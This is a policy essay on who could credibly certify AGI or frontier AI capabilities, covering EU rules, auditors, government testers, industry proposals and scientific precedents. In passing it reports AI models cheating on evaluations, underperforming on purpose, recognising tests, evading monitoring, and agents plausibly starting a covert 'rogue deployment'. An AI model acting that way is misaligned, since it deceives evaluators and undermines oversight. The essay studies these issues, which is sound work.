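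| Private frontier auditors | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Whatever the contract and the level of audit allow | How far others can trust the developer's safety claims | Buyers, insurers or regulators may rely on it |
| Licensed verification organizations (proposed) | A state licenses them and the developer picks one | The developer | What the license and the standard require | That a developer meets a standard | Some protection in lawsuits |
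| UK and US government testers | National governments | Taxpayers | What developers agree to share | Test findings | No automatic legal effect |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly | The UN and voluntary donors | Mainly published evidence | A yearly assessment of the science | Nothing binding |

### The EU's level for systemic risk

The EU's AI Act classifies a model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has such capabilities.

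A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore be due before training ends, when there is no finished model to test. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the computing it used. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the systemic-risk category.

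The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of business users. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months later if it has new reasons, and it can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The designation is a legal declaration with nearly all the parts of an adjudication, including an appeal, which the Microsoft–OpenAI panel lacked as far as outsiders know.

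It is not a declaration of AGI, though, because the Act compares a model with other models, not with people. The best models would have high-impact capabilities even if all of them were far below human level. The standard also rises as the field improves, so a model that barely qualified on its abilities in 2024 might not qualify if a developer released it unchanged in 2026.

The scientific panel consists of up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI developers. It can send the Commission a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The panel has to give its reasons, but the Commission decides how to respond.

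A designated developer must test its model for systemic risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission could not use these powers until August 2026, which left only four months before December for a contested case to arise. Even without such a case, the category has had some effect, since the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which the three big developers signed, applies only to models with systemic risk.

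Computing power is becoming a worse guide to capability. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and often far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. California and New York both use 10^26 as the threshold for a frontier model in their AI safety laws. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25, which would match the EU's.

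A lower compute threshold would help only temporarily. If developers became three times as efficient each year, a model that needed 10^25 operations to train in 2024 would need about 10^24 in 2026. This makes the Commission's power to designate a model on other grounds more important, although officials must first notice the model.

### Private auditors and licensed verifiers

Miles Brundage, who made the ten-task bet with Gary Marcus, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of frontier developers. AVERI doesn't plan to do the audits itself. In a January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing, it proposed that auditors use a company's confidential information to examine its safety and security practices as well as its models.

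AVERI defined four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies, not how capable a model is. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, roughly the best of what outside testers already do. At the highest level, auditors check continuously and can rule out deception by the developer, which might be enough for a treaty between rival countries. AVERI proposed the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

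This distinction would help a panel that had to rule on AGI. Suppose two auditors both report that a system does 80 percent of office jobs better than people. One spent two weeks with a version the developer had chosen, and the other spent six months inside the company and picked the tasks. A court or an investor should give the second report much more weight, and they could see this from a published assurance level.

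Fathom, a nonprofit, wants states to decide what outcomes AI companies should achieve and license private "independent verification organizations" to check for them. Developers would volunteer for verification and get some legal protection in return. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, was an early attempt at this. Its original version would have let developers use their certification as a defense in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The bill stalled in the state Senate that year.

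Supporters expect specialized private bodies to keep up with AI better than a legislature can, which is plausible because a verifier can update a test in a week. The legal protection that comes with certification is harder to defend. It would attract developers to a voluntary scheme, but it would also make certificates very valuable while letting developers choose who issued them. A state would have to be willing to revoke a lenient verifier's license, even if half the industry held that verifier's certificates.

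Audits have some official support without such a law. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the audits are to be internal and external, and the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

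### Government testers and the UN panel

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) come closest to a public testing laboratory for frontier models. AISI is part of a British government department, and CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. Both test models under voluntary agreements with developers, often before release, and neither is a regulator. AISI has said from the start that it does not aim to designate any system as safe.

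Independent and public testers could supply much of the evidence for a ruling on a capability level. For instance, AISI can report that a model completed a simulated cyberattack, and a developer or minister can then decide whether that is too dangerous. Separating testing from the decision protects testers from some pressure, since a finding is easier to publish when nobody loses a license because of it. It also allows a developer to release a model despite an alarming report.

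Publicly funded certifiers can still have conflicts of interest. CAISI's instructions from the Commerce Department include guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. In 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security. The finding may well have been right, but CAISI was judging foreign rivals of the companies it is supposed to help. Independent researchers could check the finding because DeepSeek had published its models' weights, but they couldn't check a finding about a secret American model in the same way.

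The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to summarize the evidence on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Its yearly report is meant to inform policy without recommending particular policies. The panel could report that most researchers believe AGI has arrived, but it has no mandate to test models or impose consequences.

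The UN panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The UN's *Panel Members* lists people who work for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. No entry names OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. One of the co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also has professional commitments related to the subject, as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI.

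Five company employees cannot outvote the other 35 members, and they know things about large models that few academics do. Including them is reasonable when the task is to summarize research, but it would be a poor choice for a ruling on a particular model. If the question were whether a Google system was AGI, one member would be judging an employer and at least two would be judging a competitor, so the UN would need rules on who must step aside.

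### Three companies' proposals for limits

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each proposed new limits on advanced AI within nine days of one another in late 2026. They disagree about what to measure, and only Microsoft's proposal clearly gives governments the final decision.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A lab would have to show that it has adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the thresholds could rise as safety methods and people's abilities improve. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify the first threshold, who would check compliance or any penalty.

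OpenAI favors perplexity as the shared measure. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are on average. If it gives every correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, called pretraining loss, which they can measure before later training teaches the model to reason and do tasks.

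Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published his company's results since GPT-3.5. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki acknowledged this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. His acceptance of that disadvantage makes the proposal easier to take seriously. But in his version, each lab would adopt the common limits itself and wait at each one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Labs would still be certifying themselves unless somebody else judged the monitoring.

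Four days after OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most serious is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful answers and actions.

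OpenAI's older models show how large those gains can be. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A rule that blocked any model with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

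The second drawback is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could adjust the last part of pretraining, for example, without harming the finished product. Making a model look weak on a capability index is harder, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about it.

Kaplan's third concern is that labs would respond to a limit on loss by using smaller base models and much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be less safe. Automated audits of four recent Claude models weakly support this. The smallest model scored 3.19 for misaligned behavior and the largest 2.67 (lower is better). But the largest was also the most aware of being tested, which may be why it scored better.

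A common limit on loss would also be hard to apply. Each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so a loss of 0.9 at OpenAI can't be compared with 0.9 at Anthropic. A common limit would require a shared text that no developer had trained on, and a neutral party to keep it secret and run the models on it. The ARC Prize Foundation does something similar with its games, but to measure loss the tester would also need the unfinished base model, which companies rarely share.

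Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a capability index after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A limit based on its index would have restrained Anthropic first. Its best released model scored 179.4 in November and an unreleased one 186.3, according to 机器之心, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal setup and OpenAI's in the public one, so the true gap could be smaller. Still, Anthropic probably didn't choose the index for its own convenience, since it was ahead on it.

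Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed outside evaluators from several organizations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the company's measurements of the pace of AI development. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators. Anthropic does not list ordering a developer to stop among the evaluators' tasks, so that power would have to come from a law or an agreement between companies. Amodei wants legislation to include embedded evaluators and speed limits that prevent AI from improving itself without human control. He has also suggested that developers wait a set number of days after training a frontier model before using it for AI research, which would give evaluators time to reach a conclusion.

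Microsoft's proposal is the closest to ordinary regulation. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of "frontier-defining" models before release, in addition to the developer's own tests and assessments by qualified third parties. Governments would set the standards and graduated limits on autonomous AI research. They could also restrict access to computing power if a capability became too dangerous for private companies to control alone. *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would be able to halt frontier releases by mid-2027. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made the case for a US law in December.

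Microsoft also wants governments to build on the standards and practices that industry is already developing. This would save years, and regulators have few people who could write capability tests from scratch. It would also give the largest companies considerable influence over the tests, even if an official applied them. Microsoft sells AI models and owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it would help write tests for itself, its partner and its competitors.

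### Whether a paid certifier pleases the client

The main objection to private certifiers is that a developer who pays for a verdict, and can hire someone else next time, will tend to get the verdict it wants. As a hypothetical example, suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for nine more years. If an unfavorable report has a 50 percent chance of losing the client, the auditor's expected loss from issuing it is $22.5 million. If a false approval has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor $100 million, the expected loss is $10 million. An auditor who cared only about money would therefore approve the system.

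Credit rating agencies provide unusually direct evidence on whether ratings depend on who pays for them, because two agencies changed who paid at different times. Investors used to pay for ratings of corporate bonds. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. In 2012 the accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's started charging them too, its ratings rose to the same level, and they rose most where it could expect larger fees or where the bonds were weaker.

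The more a rating depends on judgment, the more room the rater has to please the client. In a 2012 paper, John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined 916 collateralized debt obligations, the bundles of loans that caused large losses in the 2008 financial crisis. They found that a leading rating agency had often given its top rating to a larger share of a bundle than its own main model supported. Bundles with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. A certifier of AGI would have no comparable model and would have to use judgment at almost every step.

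More competition among certifiers may not make them more reliable. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, gained market share, the ratings of the two older agencies became more generous and predicted defaults less well. The buyers of a certificate want a favorable one, so certifiers may compete by being lenient. This is a problem for Fathom's proposal, which relies on several verifiers competing for developers' business.

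The evidence from financial audits is more mixed. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts while earning more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it, and both firms collapsed. But in a 2002 study of financially distressed companies, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam found no sign that auditors with large consulting fees were less willing to warn that a client might fail. This may be because auditors have reputations to protect and investors can sue them.

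An AI certifier would have less reason to be careful than an auditor or a credit rating agency. A bankruptcy exposes a bad audit and a default exposes a bad rating, but no comparable event would expose a mistaken certificate of AGI. If critics pointed to tasks the system fails, the certifier could reply that AGI never required them. A mistaken certificate that a model lacks a dangerous capability would be easier to discredit, because the model might help somebody carry out an attack. However, the error would then come to light only after the harm the certificate was meant to prevent.

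The best-tested remedy is to stop clients from choosing their own auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had hired and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with 473 factories (published in 2013). For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other people to repeat a sample of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment combined several changes, so it can't show which one mattered most.

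AI developers could pay into a similar pool. A levy of 0.02 percent on revenue of $50 billion would raise $10 million a year, and a public body could assign auditors at random. Repeating a sample of the tests would be easier than repeating measurements of factory smoke, since a second team can give the same model the same tasks. After Enron, the US Congress barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, required the partner in charge of an audit to be replaced every five years, and created a board to inspect audit firms. All three measures could apply to AI certifiers. But few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, so a random draw might have only three or four candidates, and many of their staff have worked for a developer or may want to.

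Pooled fees also don't help if a developer can punish a critical evaluator by refusing it access next time. METR doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, but it needs their permission to see confidential evidence and to publish it. Before Anthropic redacted the study of its AI research, METR had at least secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. A law that guaranteed access, like the EU's, would protect evaluators better because developers couldn't shut them out for writing an unfavorable report.

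## Judging models that outsiders cannot see

Even guaranteed access helps an adjudicator only if it covers the developer's strongest model, and developers often have a stronger model in-house than any they sell. A panel that tests only released products could correctly find that none of them is AGI while the developer is already using a system that is.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", the company had already been training another model since August 28. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes that model as "significantly more capable" than Astra. By the time of the briefing, thousands of AI agents running on it were working on famous open problems in mathematics. On September 5, after about 88 hours, they proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations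 for fluid flow, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed only by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

If OpenAI had declared that week that it had reached AGI, it could have meant any of several systems. Customers could use Astra, but it had only formalized the proof. The agents that found the proof ran on an internal model that was still in training, and OpenAI moved them to a newer version partway through. About 10,000 agents ran at once, with tools for running code and reading stored web pages, and one agent alone might have failed.

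OpenAI's staff also helped by telling some groups to look for a proof and others for a disproof, giving them other agents' solution to a related problem, and passing the best ideas from one group to another. This help could matter under OpenAI's Charter, which requires AGI to be "highly autonomous". A useful declaration would have to specify the version of the model, the number of agents and the help they got from people.

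Outsiders could check OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof but not the model that produced it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* pointed out that anyone can run the Lean version through a checker to verify the mathematics without relying on OpenAI. Only OpenAI provided evidence of the model's wider ability. According to 第一财经's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), OpenAI published a chart showing the model solving up to about 48 percent of a selected set of open problems, nearly three times Astra's best result. Outsiders could not rerun that test, which covered only mathematics.

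Even with full access, a judge would have trouble working out how much the agents did by themselves. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes. Reading them at one a second without a break would take 31 days, so the judge would have to rely on a sample or on another AI.

### How far release lags behind internal use

The lag varies a lot. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. It announced o3's scores in December 2024 and released a version of the model in April 2025. On August 7, 2026, it disclosed that it was working with Astra internally, and it introduced the model almost four weeks later. These periods start at different points, so they don't show that the lag is shrinking.

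In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton instead measured the gap in ability between Anthropic's best internal model and its best public one. He used a METR chart to compare them day by day from late February to late September 2026, and the average gap was about five points on Anthropic's capability index. On the same index, OpenAI's released models rose from 149 for o3 to 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra in 19 months, or about 1.4 points a month. At that pace, five points is about three and a half months of progress. If Anthropic was improving twice as fast, the gap is less than two months.

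A judge who sees only released models is therefore probably a few months behind the developer, which can be enough to change a verdict. In eight weeks in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 55 percentage points without the newer harness. The lag will grow if Anthropic, which has paused the general release of new advanced models, keeps training and using them internally.

### What each kind of access can settle

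| Access | What a judge can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What the product does for customers | Whether a refusal hides an ability, and what unreleased models can do |
| Interface without safeguards | Whether the model can do tasks that the product refuses | Whether it cheated or held back |
| Reasoning text | Whether the model shows signs of cheating, recognizing a test or failing on purpose | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
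| Weights | How much more the model can do after further training, and whether every test used the same model | Whether the developer has a stronger model |
| Training records | Whether the model trained on the test questions or on somebody's private work | How well it does on new tasks |
| Staff interviews | Which models exist, who uses them and for what | Anything the staff hide, misremember or don't know |

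Rival companies have given each other the second kind of access before. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. TechBriefly (2025) reported that each gave the other an interface to versions with fewer safeguards. If a chatbot won't explain a laboratory procedure, a tester using the ordinary product can't tell whether it is unable to or has been trained to refuse. The tester is more likely to find out with a version that has fewer safeguards.

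A model's reasoning can show whether its score reflects its ability. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR had an AI review GPT-5's reasoning before the model's release. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating. Anyone ruling on AGI would overestimate a system that cheated undetected and underestimate one that failed on purpose. Models also often recognize when they are being tested, which makes a low score weaker evidence that they lack an ability.

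METR also had OpenAI fill in an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5, and the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. But a developer could lie on such a form or make an honest mistake. In another review, METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. A judge should therefore question several staff members rather than rely on one official answer.

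Some claims depend on training records. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had put drafts of their work on related fluid problems into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer the question about training. OpenAI later wrote that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem and that the two sets of proofs differ significantly. It could not rule out that "de-identified" data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely.

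No test of the finished model could show whether it discovered the new method by itself or had already seen part of it. The training records might not show this either, if OpenAI removed the details that would link a draft to its author. The difference matters for AGI because discovering a method without having seen part of it shows more ability.

With access to the weights, a judge could measure how much the model improves with further training, but anyone who copied them would have the whole model. A judge may need that access to assess what a thief could do with a stolen model. For a ruling on AGI, the judge would usually learn more, at much less risk, by using the internal model without filters, reading its reasoning text and interviewing staff.

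### What outside testers have received

METR had two or three weeks with o3 before its release in April 2025 and about four weeks with GPT-5 that summer. When the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they cautioned that their time and resources were limited. Testers with a few weeks can show that a model has an ability, but they can't be confident that it lacks one they had little time to test. Three weeks is also too short to observe a system completing a month-long project, and a claim to have built a "highly autonomous" worker may depend on such projects. A developer that gives outsiders access only for pre-release testing never has to show them a model it doesn't plan to release.

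METR's pilot assessment avoided that last problem. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust.

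METR assessed each company rather than a single model before its release. It designed the exercise to be repeated and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. METR made no finding about AGI, but a panel could hold similar repeated reviews, asking every three months whether any system a developer has meets the definition of AGI.

The four companies could not block the report, but any of them could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its information. If a later report covered only three of the four, readers could not tell whether the fourth had declined to take part or had left after seeing what METR found. The companies could also redact non-public details, and METR disclosed redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible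 nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relationships with companies.

METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29 and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic let METR use its models for free. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR saw performance data on unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves or to Anthropic's internal systems. It therefore had to rely partly on Anthropic's own measurements.

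Reviewers' access to the same company can differ greatly from one review to the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but did not remove anything.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced better terms on October 15. Six METR researchers would get "employee-like access", with company laptops, office space and internal tools. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto and can require redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. METR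 disclosed that the studies it published on November 5 were still subject to a broader rule, which let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair for daily access, but bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't send them away, while METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

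This kind of access also makes findings harder to repeat, because a second team can't rerun a test if only the first has a company laptop. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, who thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. Companies rarely make standardized claims about risk that somebody could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She thinks people can't develop safety standards if they rely on judgments whose basis they can't see. A ruling on AGI would have the same weakness if only a panel of six saw the evidence. The panel could reduce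 this weakness by publishing the tasks and the system's success rate on each, which would reveal much less to competitors than the model's design or training methods.

### Why a denial is hard to refute

A developer can prove that it has a system with a particular ability with one good demonstration, but an outsider who wants to refute a developer's denial has to find the system. This gives developers a lot of control over what the public believes about internal models.

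The month before the Navier–Stokes proof, Anthropic had also published results from a model it had not released. *OpenAI 宣布用 AI 模型 88 小时攻克了千禧年大奖难题* (杨, 2026) reports that a Claude research model made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about where a particular function equals zero. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 percent of the relevant zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts, and the model raised that figure to 67.2 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic chose which results to publish and when, so outsiders saw the models' best work without knowing how typical it was.

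Suppose a developer tries an internal model on 20 open problems and publishes only its successes. A model with a 10 percent chance of solving each problem has an 88 percent chance of solving at least one, and a model with a 50 percent chance is almost certain to. If the developer announces a single solution, outsiders can't tell which kind of model it has. OpenAI gave more context than this. It disclosed that it had tried all the open Millennium problems, famous questions that carry $1 million prizes, and its chart showed that the model failed on more than half of the selected problems.

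Denials are harder to test. Anthropic publicly denied that AI had doubled the pace of its research, and METR could challenge that denial because it had also read the private report. Someone with only the public report and the released models could have suspected that Anthropic was wrong but could not have shown it. A panel should therefore give little weight to a developer's statement that it has nothing close to AGI unless outsiders have looked at its internal models.

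### The testing agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned

Rival developers have the skills to judge an internal model, and OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to test each other again. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the talks took place before a series of cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's technology. According to a summary of that reporting cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), the companies had started drafting contracts before abandoning the deal "for unknown reasons".

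Neither company is known to have explained what went wrong. Ehsan suggests several possible causes. A tester learns where a rival's model is weak, which the rival would normally protect as a trade secret. The tester could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice called distillation. And a written warning from a competitor could become evidence in court if the developer released the model anyway. Elon Musk, who proposed a similar scheme, thought the liability in that case "would be enormous".

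These are plausible reasons, but the companies accepted similar risks in 2025, when they tested each other's released models and published the flaws they found. Competition law probably wouldn't have stopped OpenAI. Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust exemption.

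A competitor would be a biased judge of AGI, but its bias would make a positive finding more credible. If Anthropic confirmed that OpenAI's internal model was AGI, it would be acting against its own interest, so the confirmation would count for much more than a denial. However, the companies could go easy on each other, and Ehsan warns that two dominant labs certifying each other might keep out smaller competitors without making AI much safer.

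### Developers' objections and possible answers

Developers have real reasons to limit access. Anthropic says that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Sharing a model before release also makes leaks more likely and takes up engineers' time.

Judges could answer the security objection by working in a secure room on the developer's premises, using the developer's computers and with no way to take files out. Anthropic's arrangement with METR already has some of these features. Governments could also give a few evaluators security clearances, as they do for people who inspect secret military work. METR (2026) sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organization, and limits who knows what. These measures can't stop someone from remembering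 what they saw, but the developer's own employees pose the same risk, and there are many more of them.

An AGI panel could protect trade secrets the way courts do. In patent cases, judges often let only the other side's outside lawyers and experts see a company's confidential documents, and forbid them to share the documents with their client. A panel could adopt the same rule and bar its members from working for a competing developer for, say, two years. That would make recruiting harder in a small field, where many of the best evaluators might want to remain free to take such jobs.

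The liability objection is strongest under a voluntary scheme, because a developer that invites testers creates a written record of known risks, while one that refuses them doesn't. Ehsan points out that requiring every developer to admit testers would remove this disadvantage. Developers might still be liable for ignoring a warning, as they should be.

None of this helps if judges don't know that a model exists. California requires summaries of internal risk assessments, but these wouldn't tell a panel which model to test for AGI. A law could require a developer to report any model stronger than its released ones, along with the model's scores on a standard set of tests, within two weeks of most employees getting access. METR's chart uses that access date for Anthropic's internal models, so a company can evidently identify it. But a developer could avoid the rule by giving its best model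 only to a small team, so the law would also need to cover models that do a lot of work for a few people.

Brinton would go further and allow developers to use only publicly released models for their own AI research. Outsiders could then test every model that was helping to build the next one. But the rule would also give companies a reason to release a dangerous model early, so they could use it themselves. It would also have to exempt pre-release testing. Requiring companies to report internal models and let judges test them would provide most of the same oversight without encouraging the release of dangerous models.

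## How other fields have settled contested milestones

Judges who want to assess an AI developer's unreleased model have to go inside the company. Scientists had a similar problem in deciding who had first made the heaviest chemical elements. Between 1988 and 1990, nine physicists and chemists spent about a week at each of the three laboratories involved. Mathematicians, bond traders and quantum physicists have faced disputed milestones too. An AGI panel could borrow parts of most of these fields' procedures, but it could not copy any of them whole.

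### New chemical elements

The number of protons in an atom's nucleus, called its atomic number, determines which element it is. Physicists make elements beyond number 100 by firing one kind of nucleus at another until a few pairs fuse, and they may get only a handful of atoms that last a fraction of a second. Starting in the 1960s, laboratories at Berkeley in the United States and Dubna in the Soviet Union both claimed to have discovered elements 104 and 105.

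In 1974 the international unions of chemistry (IUPAC) and physics (IUPAP) appointed three Americans, three Soviet scientists and three people from other countries to settle competing claims to the discovery of new elements. The group never met. *Recent developments concerning the discovery of elements 101-111* (Greenwood, 1997) blames this partly on the group's composition. Greenwood sat on its successor, the Transfermium Working Group. The unions excluded scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and West Germany from that group, because a West German laboratory in Darmstadt had joined the competition. If Microsoft and OpenAI had each named a third of their expert panel, its composition would have been similar to that of the 1974 group.

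The unions told the new group to write its criteria before applying them. *Criteria that must be satisfied for the discovery of a new chemical element* (Wapstra, 1991) defines a discovery as an experimental demonstration, "beyond reasonable doubt", of a nucleus with a new atomic number that exists for at least 10^-14 seconds. A nucleus needs roughly that long to acquire its outer electrons, and without them it has no chemistry. The discoverers don't have to establish the exact atomic number, only that it is new.

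The group refused to write a checklist, although the unions had asked for criteria that every discovery must satisfy. It thought that very few kinds of evidence, such as a clear X-ray spectrum, could prove a new element on their own, and that the rest counted in combinations that differ from case to case. It concluded that the only realistic method was for informed, neutral scientists to study the material and consult experts. This approach makes rulings less predictable than a list like Metaculus's does, but its criteria still work if one test disappears, as the Loebner Prize did.

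The group set its criteria before it ruled, but long after the laboratories had made their claims. Dubna, for example, first reported element 104 in 1964. Members tested draft criteria on older discoveries, mostly undisputed ones, and discussed the drafts with all three laboratories, which formally accepted the final version. The group also acknowledged that it would be unfair to judge old experiments by modern standards alone. Still, its members knew who had claimed what when they wrote the criteria, as would anyone who wrote a definition of AGI today.

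After five years and seven week-long meetings, the group ruled that Berkeley and Dubna should share the credit for both elements. The laboratories' replies appeared in Ghiorso, Seaborg and colleagues (1993), *Responses on 'Discovery of the transfermium elements'*. Albert Ghiorso and Glenn Seaborg of Berkeley called the report "riddled with errors of omission and commission". Their main complaint was about element 104. They said Dubna had for years based its claim on a radioactive signal whose reported half-life shrank from 0.3 to 0.08 seconds, and later agreed that no such signal existed. The group still credited Dubna, for separate chemical experiments whose data the group had partly reanalyzed. Ghiorso and Seaborg thought it unfair to credit a discovery based on 20-year-old data when the experimenters had not recognized it at the time. They also objected that the group had too few nuclear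 chemists and that Dubna had arranged to be the last laboratory the group visited.

The group admitted six misprints but changed none of its conclusions. Dubna thought the group had undervalued some of Dubna's papers, but wrote that by cooperating it had taken on "an obligation to respect its decision". Berkeley had also accepted the criteria, but still rejected the ruling. A contract could avoid this by binding both sides to the result in advance, which the unions had no power to do.

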